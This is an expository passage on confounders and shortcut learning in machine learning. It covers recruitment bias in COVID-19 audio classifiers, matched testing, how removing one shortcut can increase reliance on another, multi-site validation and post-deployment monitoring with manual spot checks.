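Researchers in the UK had an unusually good list of confounders when they tested whether a program could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a person's cough or voice. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) counted 93 earlier papers that reported evidence that it could, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive in a laboratory. Each person coughed once, coughed three times, breathed out sharply and read a sentence aloud. The researchers also knew each person's age, gender, symptoms and other details.

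The volunteers came through two channels. Test and Trace, the public testing service, mostly tested people because they had symptoms, and at first the study invited them only after a positive result. REACT-1 was a survey that tested a random sample of the population. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, give the numbers for the 37,018 people in the main analysis:

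| Channel | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

The channel alone could be used to classify 97% of these people correctly. A microphone can't record the channel, but it can pick up traits associated with it. The infected volunteers had a median age 12 years lower than the others, and nearly all of them had symptoms, while most of the others had none.

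COVID-19 does cause coughs, so symptoms are partly a real signal, but the way volunteers were recruited made symptoms look much more informative than they are. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation between infection and having any symptoms at 0.66 among the volunteers, compared with 0.15 in an illustrative general population. Asking the volunteers whether they had symptoms gives an AUC of 0.85, and the best audio model scored 0.846 on a random selection of volunteers.

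To remove this advantage, they used matching, which selects equal numbers of infected and uninfected people with the same recorded characteristics. For example, for each infected woman in her forties from Test and Trace with a cough and a sore throat, the matched test contains an uninfected woman with the same characteristics. They matched on channel, ten-year age band, gender, cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, blocked or runny nose, and whether the person had any symptom at all. This produced 907 pairs.

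The table gives AUCs for the same type of model. The model in the last two columns is identical, so only the choice of people differs between them:

| Recording | Random split | Test with new places and languages | Matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Breathing out | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

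Most of the apparent ability to detect COVID-19 therefore disappeared when the listed characteristics no longer predicted who was infected. The middle column shows that a test can look demanding without removing the recruitment bias. The researchers deliberately filled that test with places, first languages and ethnic groups missing from the training data, yet the score for sentences fell only to 0.800. The score was 0.818 on people who joined in later months, a test that also retained the bias.

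### What matching could not cover

An AUC of 0.619 is still clearly above chance, but the remaining signal may not come from the disease, because matching balances only the variables the researchers matched on. Two people who both answered "yes" to "cough" may cough very differently, and they may have recorded themselves at different stages of an illness or in different rooms.

A result from Pigoli and colleagues makes the remainder look even weaker. On a nearly identical matched test, their simplest audio model scored 0.60, and a model that used only the questionnaire and other personal data scored 0.59. The second model presumably used recorded characteristics that were not matched, such as fever or a changed sense of smell. An audio model might pick up the same differences indirectly, for instance because people with a fever sound tired.

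Coppock and colleagues also looked for unrecorded confounders. For each person with COVID-19, they substituted the sound measurements of the most similar person without it. Those measurements can't contain the sound of COVID-19, so if the disease were the only difference, the AUC should have dropped to 0.5. It fell from 0.60 to 0.55. They treat this as a hint of unrecorded confounders rather than proof, which seems right, because the most similar person may have another infection that sounds much the same.

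Matching also leaves out most of the participants. With only 962 uninfected people from Test and Trace and 164 infected people from REACT-1, matching by channel could have produced at most 1,126 pairs from 37,018 people. Each additional yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of categories, as in crossing, and the researchers must find pairs within each one. In the matched test, 93% of people had symptoms, so its score doesn't predict how well a screening program would work among the public.

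Coppock and colleagues built a test with a realistic mix of ages, genders and symptoms. When 20% of the uninfected people had symptoms, the audio model scored 0.733, a model using symptoms and personal data scored 0.757, and the two together scored 0.787. The study's title slightly overstates this result, since adding the audio did help significantly. But their description of the test doesn't mention balancing the recruitment channels, so part of the gain may come from how people were recruited.

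### When removing one shortcut makes things worse

Correcting for only some of the confounders may not improve a model. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing an image model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on another. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car. When Alavi used a method that gives extra weight to a first model's mistakes, the accuracy gap due to the background closed, but the gap due to the object widened to 16.4 percentage points.

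Alavi's explanation is that shortcuts can cancel each other's errors. In a simple linear model, each clue gets a weight of log(q / (1 − q)), where q is how often it matches the label in training. The model adds the weights of the clues that point to the right answer and subtracts the others, and is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the real signs of a defect match the label 75% of the time, the speed 80% and a hum 70%. Their weights are 1.10, 1.39 and 0.85. For parts on which the real signs are correct, the totals are:

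| Misleading clue | Nothing removed | Hum removed | Speed removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 2.48 | 1.95 |
| Speed | 0.56 | −0.29 | 1.95 |
| Hum | 1.64 | 2.48 | 0.25 |
| Both | −1.13 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

When only the speed is misleading, the full model is right because the hum and the real signs together outweigh the speed. Removing the hum makes the model wrong on these parts. The model then appears to rely more on speed, but it gives speed the same weight as before. (The network with two planted waves in the sleep recordings, by contrast, seemed to actually switch to the remaining wave.) The worst case still improves, from −1.13 to −0.29, and removing another shortcut can never make it worse in this model.

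The same pattern appeared in photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched the type of bird 95% of the time and added a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. Making the network ignore the background lowered its accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Making it ignore the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

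The last column of the table shows that removing speed alone makes every total positive, because the real signs (1.10) outweigh the hum (0.85). An incomplete list can therefore be enough if it contains the strongest shortcuts and the real signal outweighs the rest. But nobody can add up the weights of shortcuts they don't know about. In a test with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi corrected for four. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 percentage points on pictures in which only the other four misled the network.

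With eight shortcuts, a common test for them also failed. The test checks whether the network's answer changes when a single shortcut is changed, but it rarely did, because the other seven outweighed the change. In three of five trainings, this test found no shortcuts. A test based on the size of the change in the network's score found all eight. It is therefore better to watch the score than the final classification when hiding part of a signal.

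### Working with a partial list

The simplest way to use a partial list is as a checklist for collecting data. Pigoli and colleagues advise watching for imbalances during recruitment, while there is still time to invite more people from a missing group. Coppock and colleagues recommend publishing how participants were recruited, along with details such as symptoms, location and time since the test, and measuring what a model adds to a simple alternative, such as a questionnaire. This comparison is especially useful because it can show that a model adds little even if nobody knows why.

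*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers newer guidance, a catalogue of mistakes made when testing programs that analyse surgical video. The team compiled it through a Delphi process, in which 92 specialists answered questions over several rounds to reach agreement. The mistakes concern the data, the choice of measures, and how researchers combine and report results. One is treating frames from the same operation as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. Such a catalogue can prevent many known errors, but because it draws on experts' experience, it is least likely to include a problem that none of them has met.

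Testing at a new site, like splitting the data by bearing, doesn't require a list of confounders, and it changes many conditions at once. Reinke and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that performed substantially worse in an independent test than in its developer's own. They also describe a Google system for detecting eye disease that was accurate on past images but had problems in clinics, partly because of the conditions in which staff took the pictures.

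Such a test can find more when it covers more sites. If a hidden dependence causes trouble at one site in five, testing at one site has a 20% chance of exposing it, testing at three has a 49% chance, and testing at ten has an 89% chance. The sites also have to differ in whatever creates the dependence. The cough study's new places did not, because people there had joined through the same two channels.

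After deployment, engineers can monitor the incoming signals without labels. An alarm for unusual readings would probably detect the replacement sensor that reads 10% too high. It would miss the new power supply in factory A, where half of all recordings contain a hum both before and after the change. A better monitor would also track how often the click and the hum agree, which falls from 67.5% to 30% in factory A. But the same fall could occur in factory B if the clamp changed and the click matched only 21% of the labels. The model that follows the hum would then still be 85% accurate, compared with 10% in factory A. Without labels, the engineers could detect the change but couldn't tell whether it had made the model less accurate.

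Someone therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the model's answers by hand. If the model gets 5% of parts wrong, a weekly sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If it gets only 1% wrong, the chance is 45%, even if the model is wrong about half of the parts made under some rare condition. Checking extra parts after every repair, new supplier or change of settings would make related errors more likely to be found, but only if someone logs these changes. Each confirmed error is worth keeping with everything known about how the recording was made, since it may be the first example in which relying on an unlisted confounder gives the wrong answer.
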